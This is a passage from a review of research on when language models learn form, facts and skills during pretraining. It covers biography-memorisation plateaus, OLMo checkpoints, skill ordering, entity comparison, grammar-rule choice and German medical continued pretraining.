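Each invented person has a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and current city. A program draws the values at random, so no fact follows from any other. Each biography has one sentence per attribute, such as "James Frida Zhu holds a degree in Statistics", and the sentences come in random order.

Every attribute has 25 possible wordings. For each person, the model trains on 20 of them and the researchers test it on the other five. A model that had only memorised sentences would fail, because its training data never describes that person in the test wordings. The name and the kind of attribute always come before the value, so the model has all the information it needs to predict the value. Shuffling the sentences was crucial for passing this test, and some variety in the wording was also necessary.

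Most of the experiments used a transformer with 44 million weights, which is smaller than the smallest Pythia model.

### A loss of ln 200

There are 200 universities, all equally common. Suppose a model has learned how the sentences go and which universities exist, but not who went where. The best it can do is give each university a probability of 1/200, so its loss on the name of the university is

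−ln(1/200) = ln 200 ≈ 5.3 nats.

If the model later gives the right university a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.01 nats. The same calculation works for the other attributes:

| Attribute | Possible values | Loss without knowing the person (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of study | 100 | 4.6 |
| University | 200 | 5.3 |
| Employer | 500 | 6.2 |
| Birthplace | 800 | 6.7 |
| Current city | 800 | 6.7 |
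| Date of birth | about 75,000 | 11.2 |

(The program draws year, month and day separately, so some birth dates are impossible, such as 31 February.) The average of the six is about 6.8 nats, which Zucchet and colleagues call the no-knowledge baseline. A model with a lower average loss must have learned something about particular people.

The loss went through three phases. In the first, which was very short, it fell to the baseline. The model could then write a fluent sentence and name a real university, but it was correct about one time in 200. In the second, the loss stayed at the baseline and accuracy stayed near zero. In the third, the loss fell towards zero as the model learned who had which attribute.

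Here the model learns surface statistics before facts, and the lead is unusually clear because the baseline shows exactly how well a model can do with no facts about anyone. The model first predicts a value from the kind of attribute alone, and later from the attribute and the name together. This resembles the order in the Pythia models, which matched word pairs before longer sequences. Zucchet and colleagues compare the change to the step from bigrams to trigrams, except that the units are whole names and kinds of attribute instead of tokens.

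### What sets the length of the plateau

The plateau got longer as the population grew. For N people, it ended after about

0.43 × N^0.81 steps.

That gives about 1,100 steps for 16,000 people, 3,400 for 64,000 and 5,900 for 128,000. A model trained on 128,000 people and stopped at step 5,000 would therefore produce well-formed biographies but have learned almost nothing about the people in them. As in the linear network, stopping early can make a temporary lead permanent.

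The plateau lengthens slightly less than in proportion to the population. When the population grows eightfold, from 16,000 to 128,000 people, the plateau becomes only 5.4 times as long, so each person has appeared in training about a third fewer times by the time the plateau ends.

Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the network may be stuck near a saddle point during the plateau, or that it may lack evidence, since it must read several biographies of the same person to learn that the values belong to that person. They think the near-proportional growth favours the second explanation. The three phases appeared at every learning rate, batch size and population size they tried, in models of up to 400 million weights, and in a recurrent model without attention. The length of the plateau depended more on the data than on model size.

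### Learning where to look

The network changes during the plateau even though the loss stays flat. Earlier research suggests that transformers recall facts in three steps. Early attention layers gather the parts of a name at its last token, feed-forward layers then act like a lookup table that maps the name to the person's attributes, and late attention layers pick out the attribute that the sentence calls for.

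Late attention also affects how quickly the model learns. When the model predicts the wrong university, training has to adjust the weights that process the name. The correction reaches those weights if the model is attending to the name at that moment. Otherwise, training spreads the correction over irrelevant tokens and learning is slow.

To test this, the researchers trained a reference model and saved it at several points. They then trained a second model from the same starting weights, but replaced its attention patterns throughout training with those of a saved copy. The second model learned faster when the copy came from later in the plateau, and it had no plateau when the copy came from after it.

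This result suggests that a lack of evidence about each person doesn't fully explain the plateau. The second model read no more biographies than an ordinary one, yet it began learning facts at once. A model seems to use much of the evidence it gathers during the plateau to learn that names matter, which it needs to learn only once for everybody.

Attention patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained network. By then the model had learned to attend to the words that show which kind of attribute is coming, because those are enough to guess a plausible value. When predicting a value, it paid little attention to the name in this early phase and steadily more during the plateau. The early solution therefore interfered with learning the facts for a while, much as the rival strategy in BERT interfered with learning grammar, though here the model always recovered. Zucchet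 and colleagues acknowledge that the attention measurements are only correlational, but the replacement experiment is an intervention.

### A few famous people

In the experiments so far, every person appeared equally often. Zucchet and colleagues also let some people appear far more often, making the frequency of the i-th most common person proportional to 1/i^α. If α is 0, everyone is equally common. If α is 0.7, the most common of 64,000 people appears about 2,300 times as often as the least common.

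Uneven data shortened the plateau. The model can learn from a few frequent names that names matter, and this carries over to everyone else. An α between 0.6 and 0.8 gave the shortest plateau whatever the size of the population. Higher values were worse, probably because the model started to memorise the few people it saw most often. After the plateau, uneven data slowed learning because the model rarely saw the people it still had to learn. Uneven data therefore helped most in short runs and with large populations, where the plateau would otherwise take up much of training.

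A schedule can combine the two benefits by training the model first on a small group of people and then on everyone equally. With 128,000 people and 16,000 steps, accuracy was 94.9%. A model trained on only 83,000 of them reached 97.7% on those people but could answer for only about 63% of the whole population. Zucchet and colleagues did not tune the schedule much, and nobody knows whether it would help with ordinary text.

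### Confident answers about people the model never met

The training text doesn't include the universities of people outside the training population, so 5.3 nats remains the best possible loss on those universities. Models performed at about this level during the plateau. Soon after it ended, their loss on 16,000 unseen people rose above 5.3 nats because they had started to give high probabilities to particular wrong answers.

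If a model gives one university a probability of 0.6 for an unknown person and spreads the rest over the other 199, its top guess is right once in 200 times. Its average loss is about 6.2 nats, worse than if it gave all 200 universities equal probability. Zucchet and colleagues call such answers hallucinations. They appeared at the same time as knowledge about the people in the training text, perhaps as a by-product of the same mechanism. The models were less confident about people who weren't in the training text, so checking confidence could catch some of these errors.

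For people who are not in the training data, fluency always stays ahead of factual accuracy. The models write about them as fluently as about people they were trained on, and more training on the same population cannot make those sentences true. The biographies never contain a sentence such as "nobody knows where she studied", so the models had no examples of saying that a fact is unknown.

When the researchers continued training a model on new biographies only, its accuracy on the original 64,000 people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some old biographies helped somewhat. The attention patterns hardly changed, and a tiny network with no attention showed the same collapse, so the damage probably occurs in the feed-forward layers that store the facts. The model's ability to look up a person, which it acquires first, survived better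 than the facts it had stored about each one. Further training on people who had appeared only rarely in the earlier training caused no such collapse and raised accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 70%.

### Real facts in OLMo-7B

Real training text has no clear population, and some facts occur far more often than others. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested 160 well-known facts on the finished OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, and on 40 checkpoints from step 5,000 to step 200,000 of its training. They divided the facts into those whose answer is a place, such as the capital of Canada, and those whose answer is a person, such as the director of *The Godfather*.

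The model first got 80% of the place facts right at step 25,000, after roughly 100 billion tokens, and 80% of the person facts at step 70,000, after roughly 290 billion. For the person facts, the right name was often among the model's ten most probable answers before it became the most probable. Hakimi and colleagues conclude that the model had relevant candidates fairly early but still had to learn to rank them. They suspect that the person facts took longer to learn because the training data contain many more prominent people than prominent places.

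Models trained on the invented biographies narrow their answers in a similar way, from any university to the right one, but ranking the right answer in the top ten already takes much more than knowing that a director is a person. The comparison between the two groups is rough because each kind of fact has only 12 to 20 examples, the "place" group also includes official languages and sports, and the test checks only the first token of the answer, so a first name may be enough. The averages could also hide plateaus for single facts, just as a smooth loss curve can hide sudden gains.

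The share of attention heads that contributed to the answers grew from 11% to 41%. Heads that contributed to almost every answer appeared first, and heads that specialised in single answers appeared later and kept changing. The feed-forward layers looked much steadier, which seems at odds with how fragile stored facts were in the biography experiments. But the method treats each layer's thousands of feed-forward neurons as one unit, so it could easily miss changes to individual stored facts.

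### Facts learned and lost again

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models on English Wikipedia after marking every mention of a person, place or other entity, including indirect mentions such as "the team". This let them count how often a model had been trained on text that mentions, for example, both a film and its screenwriter. They tested a model with 1 billion weights every 20,000 training steps and counted a fact as learned if the model answered at least one question about it correctly.

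The model learned frequent facts more often than rare ones, but it also lost them more often. Between checkpoints, 5.2% of the facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times went from right to wrong, while 8% of those that had appeared at most ten times went from wrong to right. The model learned the largest share of facts in the last 20,000 steps, even though the learning rate was lowest then. Learning peaked at different times for different kinds of fact, between steps 60,000 and 80,000 for people's religions and between steps 80,000 and 100,000 for countries. Part of the variation may come from how explicitly the text names the people and things involved. Among very frequent facts, those the model got right had more often appeared with both names spelled out.

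Larger models may also learn some knowledge late. In *What Improves During Pretraining?*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) used eight models trained on web pages from different years to find questions whose answers were much more probable in some years than in others. Early in training, six other models were no more accurate on these questions than on stable ones. By the end, they did better on these questions in 34 of 36 comparisons, by 7.3 points on average on a scale where guessing scores 0. But the gap shrank to 1.4 points when the researchers adjusted for how difficult the questions were for the eight models, so this is only weak evidence that models learn unevenly covered knowledge later.

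### Known in one format and not in another

Each of these studies uses a particular kind of question to determine when a model learns a fact. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) examined whether the timing changes with the kind of question. They followed 230 facts through 105 checkpoints of the 7-billion-weight OLMo-3 and tested each fact in six formats, including completing a sentence, answering an open question, choosing among options and judging whether a statement is true.

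Suppose the model can already complete "The capital of France is" and can handle multiple-choice questions about other facts. If it stores each fact in one place that every format can reach, it should now be able to pick Paris from a list. The fact did not appear in the second format by the expected checkpoint in 47.9% of the 1,031 cases that Elhelo and colleagues could test. The figure was 50.3% for the 32-billion-weight model. A fact that arrived one checkpoint late counts as a failure, so these figures do not show how long the delays were. A stricter definition of knowing a fact left fewer cases to test and lowered the larger model's rate to 33.5%.

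When a model first showed that it knew a fact by producing the answer, it showed the same knowledge in other formats on time in 40% to 90% of cases, excluding true-or-false judgements, which behaved differently. When it first showed the knowledge by only recognising the answer, the range was 3% to 42%. Recognising an answer probably requires less knowledge, so a researcher who tests with multiple-choice questions will tend to date facts earlier than one who asks the model to write the answer, and will find a shorter lead for form.

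In finished OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 models, Elhelo and colleagues also found small sets of neurons and attention heads that the model needed for one fact in one format. Typically, switching off such a set lowered accuracy by 29% to 89% on that fact in that format, but by at most 8% on the same fact in other formats or on other facts. This suggests that a model partly learns the same fact several times over. However, the researchers selected facts that the models knew well in every format, and their search favored sets that affected only one format.

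### Five Romanian models and the same 131 billion tokens

The biography experiments showed that a model's size has little effect on when it starts to learn facts, but size may still affect how many it ends up learning. In *NEUROGRAF v1*, Rotaru (2026) trained five Romanian models, with between 160 million and 6 billion weights, on the same 131 billion tokens in the same order. This gave the smallest model 791 tokens per weight and the largest 22.

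Rotaru tested grammar with 100 sentence openings, each with a correct and an incorrect continuation. The score is the average log-probability per token of the correct continuation minus that of the incorrect one. He tested knowledge with 1,000 four-choice questions from the Romanian edition of *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, taking the answer with the highest probability after the question as the model's choice. The last column below estimates how many questions a model answers from knowledge, assuming it guesses on the rest.

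| Weights | Grammar margin | Quiz, % correct | Known answers, if the rest are guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 1.47 | 35.9 | 15% |
| 560 million | 1.61 | 42.2 | 23% |
| 1.5 billion | 1.71 | 51.6 | 35% |
| 3.2 billion | 1.77 | 61.4 | 49% |
| 6 billion | 1.78 | 65.0 | 53% |

A margin of 1.47 means the correct continuation is typically about 4.3 times as probable per token as the incorrect one. At 1.78, it is 5.9 times as probable. All five models assigned clearly higher probability to correct grammar early in training, and the two largest ended up almost equal. On the quiz, each tenfold increase in model size added about 20 points.

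More text did not make up for the smallest model's size. It reached between 34% and 38% on the quiz fairly early and stayed in that range through most of its training. Its 90% point for facts therefore came early, but its score for facts was low and far behind its score for grammar. Grammar's lead in score is permanent for this model, as form's lead over meaning was for the small models that learned the form of "let alone" but never its meaning.

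This is good evidence that size limits how many facts a model can hold, because every model trained on the same text in the same order with the same tokenizer. It is less clear that grammar needs so much less room, because the 100 grammar items test only simple contrasts. Rotaru trained each size only once. The quiz also measures more than stored facts, and its scores depend on the scoring method. When he divided the log-probability of an answer by its length in bytes instead of tokens, the 1.5-billion-weight model's score rose from 51.6% to 56.4%, but the order of the five models stayed the same.

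The benefit of size also varied by subject. A model ten times larger scored about 26 points higher on history and 13 points higher on science and technology, where the trend was much less regular.

Between neighbouring checkpoints, anywhere from a few dozen to more than 100 of the 1,000 answers changed from right to wrong or back, often with little effect on the number correct. Rotaru warns against calling this forgetting, because a tiny shift in probability can change which of two nearly tied answers ranks first. The same caution applies to the facts that the Wikipedia models seemed to lose.

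A larger model can hold more facts, but each fact still has to appear often enough in the training text for the model to learn it. The Wikipedia models also came in several sizes, all trained on identical text. Gottesman and colleagues found that going from 170 million to 1 billion weights helped with facts whose two entities appeared together in at least 100 passages, but made little difference for rarer ones. OLMo-2, with 1 billion weights and far more training text, answered 13.9% of the same questions, compared with 7.4% for the Wikipedia models, and most of the difference came from rare facts.

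## The order of 91 skills, and experiments that changed the order

The experiments on "let alone" and on invented biographies each followed one or two abilities, while Liu and colleagues followed 91 skills in the same models in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* They suspected that skills appear in much the same order in every model, and that a skill made up of simpler ones appears after them. They call this the implicit curriculum hypothesis because nobody arranges the training text into lessons.

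### From copying to arithmetic

Of the 91 tasks, 53 are simple and 38 are composite, meaning they chain simple operations together. Each prompt shows the model how the task works, and an answer counts only if it matches the correct one exactly.

| Kind of task | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | gTpigTHK | gTpigTHK |
| String operation | b | B |
| Word form | run | running |
| Fact extraction | John gave 5 apples to Mary. How many apples? | 5 |
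| Coreference | Alice told Bob that she would be late. Who is "she"? | Alice |
| Logic | Rain makes the ground wet, and it rains. Is the ground wet? | yes |
| World knowledge | Afghanistan | Kabul |
| Multistep arithmetic | 3 + 4, then multiply by 2 | 14 |
| Composite: word form, then capitals | run | RUNNING |
| Composite: translate, then reverse | hola | olleh |

Copying came first. Many string operations followed, then fact extraction and coreference (working out which person or thing a word refers to), then logic, then simple world knowledge, and finally multistep arithmetic and harder reasoning. When Liu and colleagues describe individual tasks, they put simple coreference earlier, next to copying, and word forms before translation.

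Models seem to learn to use information in the prompt before they learn to recall or calculate information that isn't there. This fits the order better than saying that they learn form before content. To say how many apples John gave, a model has to use what the sentence tells it, and models could do this before they could name capitals. Writing a word backwards requires no knowledge of its meaning, yet most composite tasks that involve reversal stayed at zero throughout training, probably because a model receives a common word as a single token, without its separate letters.

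None of the tasks measures style or fluency, so the study doesn't show when models learn them. Liu and colleagues tested about 20 checkpoints of each model from its first trillion tokens, or its first 300 billion for the Pythia models. Neighbouring checkpoints are usually tens of billions of tokens apart, and by the first one a model has already passed through its early n-gram phases. Some tests are also too short to show precisely when a model learns a skill. One has only five items, so a single lucky answer can put a model over the threshold.

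### How closely the models agree

To compare two models, Liu and colleagues ranked the tasks by the first checkpoint at which each model got 80% right, then calculated the rank correlation between the two lists. The correlation is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If one model learns five skills in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another in the order 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the correlation is 0.8. So the correlation can be 0.8 even when a fair number of neighbouring skills have swapped places.

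Across all pairs of models, the average correlation was 0.81, with a range from 0.64 to 0.93. Liu and colleagues list nine models from four families: three OLMo-2 models, one OLMo-3 model, three Pythia models, and Amber and Crystal from the LLM360 project. Nine models make 36 pairs, but they report 45, the number for ten, and their table of correlations includes a tenth model, the Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights. Leaving it out barely changes the average, which is 0.82 over the other 36 pairs.

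The result depends much more on how they date a skill. An appendix repeats the comparison with other rules, for 36 pairs:

| A model has a skill once it reaches | Average correlation | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% correct | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 80% correct at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| half of its own best score | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 80% of its own best score | 0.50 | 0.08 |

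Under the relative rules, the average agreement falls to about half, and for some pairs of models it disappears. The correlation between the Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights and the OLMo-2 model with 13 billion is 0.66 when the rule is 80% correct, and 0.08 when it is 80% of each model's best score.

The close agreement under a fixed threshold may partly reflect how hard the tasks are. Every model reaches 80% late or never on a hard task, and Liu and colleagues put all the skills a model never acquired into one group at the end of its list. As a result, two models that fail the same tasks count as agreeing on when they learned them. The study is therefore good evidence that skills become usable in a similar order, but much weaker evidence that they reach their 90% points in a similar order.

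### Skills that came before their parts

To test whether composite skills build on simple ones, Liu and colleagues compared when models learned each composite task with when they learned its parts. In 54 of 76 cases, models learned the composite task no earlier than either part. In 19 they learned it before one part, and in 3 before both. Liu and colleagues don't explain how 38 composite tasks give 76 cases.

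Even the 54 cases are weaker evidence than they look, because a composite task would usually pass the 80% threshold later than its parts even if the model didn't have to learn the parts first. If a model gets each of two operations right 85% of the time and its errors on them are independent, it gets the chain right only 72% of the time, so both parts have passed the threshold but the composite has not.

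The 22 exceptions show that a model can sometimes do a composite task before it passes the test for one of its parts. The three composites that came before both of their parts all involve giving a first letter. The example for the simple version of that task is a whole sentence, while the composite versions use single words, which may be easier.

Liu and colleagues also looked for composition in the models' internal activity. For each task, they averaged the activity at the point where the model begins its answer, using only prompts that the model got right. They then left out one composite task and predicted its learning curve from the curves of the tasks with the most similar activity. On average, the predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. When they used only simple tasks, the average error grew by about 13.5 percentage points. Composite skills therefore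 seem to share something that is not apparent from their parts. These results show that tasks with similar activity have similar learning curves, but not that learning one task causes a model to learn another.

### Is France larger than Brazil?

Models from four families may have learned the skills in a similar order because they all train by predicting the next token, or because they all train on similar text. Telling these explanations apart requires changing the text. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, using a kind of question that a model can answer in three ways.

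One of their examples asks whether France or Brazil is larger. France occurs about 211 million times in the training text of the OLMo-2 models and Brazil about 67 million times. A model that picks the more common name answers France, as does a model that always picks the first country mentioned. Only a model that compares the areas, about 0.55 million square kilometres for France and 8.5 million for Brazil, answers Brazil. Picking the more common name is a reasonable strategy in general, because larger countries tend to appear more often in text. The correlation between mentions and area is 0.62 on logarithmic scales.

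To find out which strategy a model was using, Chan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to its choices at each checkpoint:

log-odds of choosing the first country = a × log(count₁/count₂) + b × log(area₁/area₂) + c.

Here count₁ and count₂ are how many times the model has seen each name so far. For France and Brazil, in that order, the count term is a × 1.15, which favours France, and the area term is b × (−2.74), which favours Brazil. The constant c measures any preference for the name listed first or last. The researchers asked about every pair in both orders so that a preference for a particular country would not affect c.

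They then removed one term at a time and measured how much less accurately the regression predicted the model's choices. For instance, if the regression predicts 90% of the choices with all three terms and 75% without the counts, the count term has an importance of 15 points. This shows which strategy best describes the model's answers, but not how the model arrives at them.

### How much practice, and how even the names

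Chan and colleagues trained models with 163 million weights on 1.1 billion tokens. Models this small did not learn the comparison from ordinary text, so the researchers replaced part of the text with sentences that state the correct answer. They varied the share of such sentences:

| Comparison sentences in the training text | Picks the more common name | Picks by position | Picks the right answer |
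|---|---|---|---|
| None | Strongest at step 200, faded by step 1,000 | To the end of training | Never |
| 0.01% | Same | To the end of training | Never |
| 0.1% | Same | For a short time | From about step 2,500 |
| 1% | Same | Never | Within the first 1,000 steps |

The early reliance on name frequency was the same in all four conditions, but only some models got beyond surface cues. Models given 0.1% practice data, or about 1.1 million tokens, learned to compare areas, while those given a tenth of that never did and were still choosing by position at the end of training. As with the biographies, how long the lead lasts depends on the data, in this case on the amount of relevant practice.

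In ordinary text a few country names are very common and most are rare. In OLMo-2's training text, for example, China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million times. Chan and colleagues then selected passages so that every country appeared about equally often. They did the same for the comparison sentences and trained models on all four combinations of even and uneven data.

When the ordinary text was uneven, the models went through a strong frequency phase, whether or not the comparison sentences were even. When the ordinary text was even, the phase was much weaker, and it nearly disappeared when the comparison sentences were even too. Models trained on the fully even data also learned the correct comparison earliest and best. The same happened when the question was about economic output instead of area. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*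 reported in an earlier abstract, for the ICML conference, that the phase disappears when entities become equally common, but the full paper's claim that it nearly disappears is safer.

This is strong evidence that uneven name frequencies cause the early preference for common names, because the preference changed when the researchers changed the frequencies. However, they acknowledge that evening out the mentions also changed the topics of the text, since they had to drop passages about much-discussed countries and add passages about obscure ones.

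Chan and colleagues cite the biography experiments as showing that balanced data shorten the plateau before a model recalls facts, but in those experiments moderately uneven data shortened it. The two results need not conflict, because balancing the data removes a shortcut only when frequency gives a clue to the answer. How often a country appears gives a clue to its size, but how often a person appeared in the biographies gave no clue to their university.

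Models also relied much less on how common a name was as training went on, but they never stopped completely. Late in training on uneven data, they were still more accurate on pairs in which the right answer was the more common name. Michaelov and colleagues found a similar pattern for ordinary words, with finished models still giving common words too much probability.

### The same phases in OLMo-2

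Chan and colleagues applied the same regression to 26 checkpoints of each of four OLMo-2 models, which had trained on ordinary text without added comparisons. All four began by favouring common names and then chose by position. The models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights never got beyond choosing by position. The 13-billion-weight model started to compare areas correctly after about 1 trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-weight model after about 400 billion.

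The frequency phase was hard to see because the first public checkpoint comes after several billion tokens, so the researchers repeated the first 1,000 training steps of the smallest model. Within 200 steps, frequency was the best predictor of the model's choices on most of their nine comparison tasks, which include the ages of famous people and facts about films and universities.

They also reversed the questions, asking which country or university is smaller, so that choosing the more common name is usually wrong. At the first checkpoint of the 32-billion-weight model, after 9 billion tokens, frequency was still the strongest influence on eight of the nine reversed tasks, and on 15 of all 18 versions. The early preference for common names therefore can't be rough knowledge of sizes, because a model with that knowledge would have chosen the less common name when asked for the smaller country.

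Not every task went through all three phases, and for some tasks even the largest model struggled to learn the right comparison. When a task went through more than one phase, the order was mostly the same. These results come from observing finished training runs, so they can't show that name frequencies cause the early phase in large models, and the only causal evidence is from the small models.

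The 7-billion-weight model failed even though most of its other abilities were far ahead of those of the 163-million-weight models. A model of that size can have good grammar and know many facts, yet still answer a question about two countries based on which one comes last. The small models overcame this with a million tokens of practice, so the larger model's failure may be due more to a lack of text that makes comparing useful than to a lack of capacity. Chan and colleagues consider both explanations and suggest that a model adopts the correct method only when it has enough relevant text for its capacity.

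### Unicorns that sing

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, studied a similar choice in grammar. They trained small transformers with a vocabulary of 72 words to turn statements into questions. English does this by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front of the sentence. A model could learn to move the first auxiliary, which is a rule about word order, or the auxiliary of the main clause, which is the correct rule and depends on sentence structure.

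| Statement | Moving the first auxiliary | Moving the main auxiliary |
|---|---|---|
| My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? |
| My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |

The questions in the training data were all like the one about the unicorn and the dogs, where both rules give the same result. The test used sentences like the one about the unicorn who doesn't sing, on which a model that has learned the correct rule scores 100% and a model that follows word order scores 0%. Both models score 100% on new sentences of the kind they trained on, so an ordinary test could not distinguish them.

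A clause is centre-embedded when it interrupts another clause, as "who doesn't sing" does. When the extra clause comes at the end, like "that do wait", the sentence is right-branching. In a right-branching sentence the subject is next to its verb, so a model can match them using word pairs alone. A centre-embedded clause can put any number of words between them, and a model then does better by tracking the sentence's structure.

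The training questions could not contain centre-embedded clauses without giving away the answer. Qin and colleagues therefore added a second exercise, in which the model simply repeats a statement, and varied the statements it had to repeat. They trained 50 models on each version of the data, differing only in their random seeds:

- Without any statements to repeat, all 50 models failed to learn the structural rule.
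- With only right-branching statements, all 50 failed as well.
- With only centre-embedded statements, the models strongly favoured the structural rule.

So the models used sentences that were not questions to choose a rule for questions. Linguists have long argued about which examples a child must hear to learn a grammatical rule. Qin and colleagues see their result as support for David Lightfoot, who argued that simple examples of a rule can be enough if the child hears richer sentences elsewhere.

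A second task gave a similar result. The models had to put sentences such as "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled" into the present tense. The correct verb is "smiles", but a model that goes by the nearest noun writes "smile". When only 5% of the training sentences were centre-embedded, most models did worse than guessing on test sentences like this one. At 50%, most models got them right.

### When the rules compete

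Earlier research had found that small transformers can switch from a word-order rule to a structural one if they train long enough. Researchers call this structural grokking, because the switch comes long after the models have mastered the training examples. Qin and colleagues argue that the switch occurs only when the training data include some examples that favour each rule, and that otherwise the model adopts one of the rules immediately.

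In mixed data, the outcome often depended on chance. A run's instability was measured as the average change in its test score between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. For example, scores of 90%, 20% and 80% at three successive checkpoints change by 70 and then 60 points, an average of 65. Every run that became stable ended near 100% or near 0%, having settled on one of the rules. When 10% of the statements were right-branching, some stable runs ended at each extreme, although they had the same data. Other runs kept swinging between the two rules. A researcher who trained only one model on this data might have reported lasting reliance on word order, lasting mastery of structure or no clear result.

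The variety of sentence structures in the training data also mattered. Qin and colleagues counted structures without regard to the particular words, so "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" share one structure. When the centre-embedded statements had fewer than five structures, the models handled the structures they had seen but could not extend the rule to new ones. With 5 to 20, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, the models reliably learned the structural rule. But when 99% of the statements were right-branching and only the remaining 1% varied in structure, greater variety made the models commit to the word-order rule. Variety leads a model to adopt some general rule, and the presence of embedded clauses determines which one.

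These experiments show that models do not always learn a surface rule before a structural one, and that some never move past the surface rule. Qin and colleagues caution that their setting is artificial and that the findings may not carry over to larger models or to models that learn many tasks at once. Ordinary English contains many centre-embedded sentences, so a model trained on it will probably see some, unlike the 50 models that never did.

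### Does the task or the text set the order?

Michaelov and colleagues suspect that next-token prediction itself causes the n-gram phases. On the strongest reading of their results, any system that learns to predict the next word must learn word frequencies and short sequences before anything more abstract. They also cite research in which models learned n-grams from the training data before they could continue sequences from earlier in the same text. The order is fixed if the later ability depends on the earlier one, but the fact that one came first doesn't prove that it does.

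Their results are good evidence that the phases don't depend on one network design or size. They are weaker evidence about the task and the kind of text, because all the models shared both, and either could explain the phases. Each model trained on either the Pile or OpenWebText. When Michaelov and colleagues took the n-gram counts from the collection that a model had not trained on, the regressions gave nearly the same results. The two collections are evidently so similar in this respect that comparing them could hardly reveal an effect of the text.

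Predicting the next token is not necessary for a model to learn simple patterns before complex ones, though it may still influence the details of that order. Refinetti and colleagues found that image classifiers, which do not predict tokens, learn simple statistics before complex ones. Rende and colleagues trained one model to fill in hidden words and another to predict the next word, using the same collection of stories, and found that both learned small groups of words before large ones.

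Biderman and colleagues raise the other possibility, that networks may simply learn whatever patterns are disproportionately common in their data, and that nature, or the way people collect data, favours patterns with simple descriptions. They suggest this could connect the distributional simplicity bias with spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn smooth functions before rapidly varying ones. The linear network of Saxe and colleagues is consistent with this idea, because it learns patterns in order of strength, whether or not they are simple. But Biderman and colleagues make the suggestion in only one sentence of a position paper and did not test it.

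The best evidence that training data affects the surface phase comes from Chan and colleagues and from Qin and colleagues, who changed the data and kept the task the same. Their results show that the data can weaken the phase, lengthen it, make it permanent or let a model skip it, but not that the data can reverse the order. In the comparisons of countries, no mixture of text made models compare areas first and rely on name frequency afterwards. One would expect this if some strategies are harder to learn than others, however common the relevant examples are. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that name frequency can be read off token counts, while using position depends on patterns of sentence structure and comparing areas requires a model to recall two facts and use them.

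In their Wikipedia models, Gottesman and colleagues found that how often a fact appears in the training text is the key to whether a model learns it, but doesn't fully explain when models learn and lose facts.

The dispute is hard to settle partly because both explanations predict the same order for the n-gram phases. In any text, the word "cat" occurs at least as often as the pair "the cat", which occurs at least as often as any longer sequence containing it. If networks learn common patterns first, they should therefore learn single words before pairs and pairs before triples. They should also learn in that order if next-token prediction forces them to go through n-grams.

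A text in which every word is equally common would separate the two better. It could still have strong regularities in its pairs and longer sequences, as the small corpus of apples and pears did. A model trained on such a text would have no differences in word frequency to learn first, so if frequency sets the order, it should learn the longer regularities from the start. Evening out the frequencies of country names did something like this for a few hundred names, and the first phase nearly disappeared. None of the studies here evened out the frequencies of a whole vocabulary.

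Both explanations leave out the optimiser, which might also affect the order of learning. A simplified version of Muon reversed that order in the linear network without any change to the data or the task. The models of Michaelov and colleagues and of Chan and colleagues could therefore share an order partly because of how their weights were adjusted, which neither study varied.

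## Style and knowledge in models trained further on German medical text

Nearly all the models discussed so far started from random weights, so it is perhaps unsurprising that they learned common words before rare facts. Doll and colleagues instead took eight models that could already write German and follow instructions, and trained them further on medical text. They measured the models' medical knowledge separately from how good their answers looked to a judge.

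### Continued pretraining and merging

Continued pretraining resumes a model's pretraining with text from a single field. Doll and colleagues used eight models with between 0.5 billion and 8 billion weights, four from each of two Qwen generations, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.

The medical text came from *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, an earlier study by the same group (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026). The group had a language model sort about 260,000 German web pages into medical and non-medical ones, then trained a small classifier on the result. From 428 million pages, the classifier selected 7.3 million, about 9.5 billion tokens. The source collection includes blogs, news articles and forum posts, and the researchers warn that it may contain misinformation. They trained each Qwen model on the medical text for one pass and saved 18 checkpoints at logarithmic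 intervals.

Further training on medical text can damage other abilities. The Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights solved 71% of the school maths problems in GSM8K before the medical training and 58% after it. To repair such damage, Doll and colleagues merged every checkpoint with the original model, combining the two sets of weights into one without further training. They used spherical interpolation, which moves along an arc from one set to the other. If two lists of weights have length 1 and point 60 degrees apart, their plain average has a length of only 0.87, but the midpoint of the arc has a length of 1. After merging, the Qwen3 model solved 72% of the maths problems.

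Merging might also have removed some of the new medical knowledge, but in the earlier study it changed the average exam scores of two models with about 7 billion weights by less than half a point.

### Exams, a judge and a count of words

The researchers measured knowledge with multiple-choice exams in German. Professional translators prepared the questions on anatomy, clinical knowledge and college medicine, and a fourth set was machine-translated. The earlier study reports that many of the college medicine questions have wrong answer keys. The later study uses the same three subjects because they have the fewest errors among the medical ones. If both are right, some of the measured knowledge is still noise.

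To measure the quality of longer answers, Doll and colleagues gave each checkpoint and its original model 216 machine-translated medical questions. GPT-5-mini read the two answers to each question in random order and picked the better one or declared a tie. It was told to consider correctness, clarity, completeness and relevance, so its preference was not supposed to depend on style alone.

The Davidson model, a statistical method for paired comparisons, turns these verdicts into scores. It gives each model a quality π, and the probability that A beats B is

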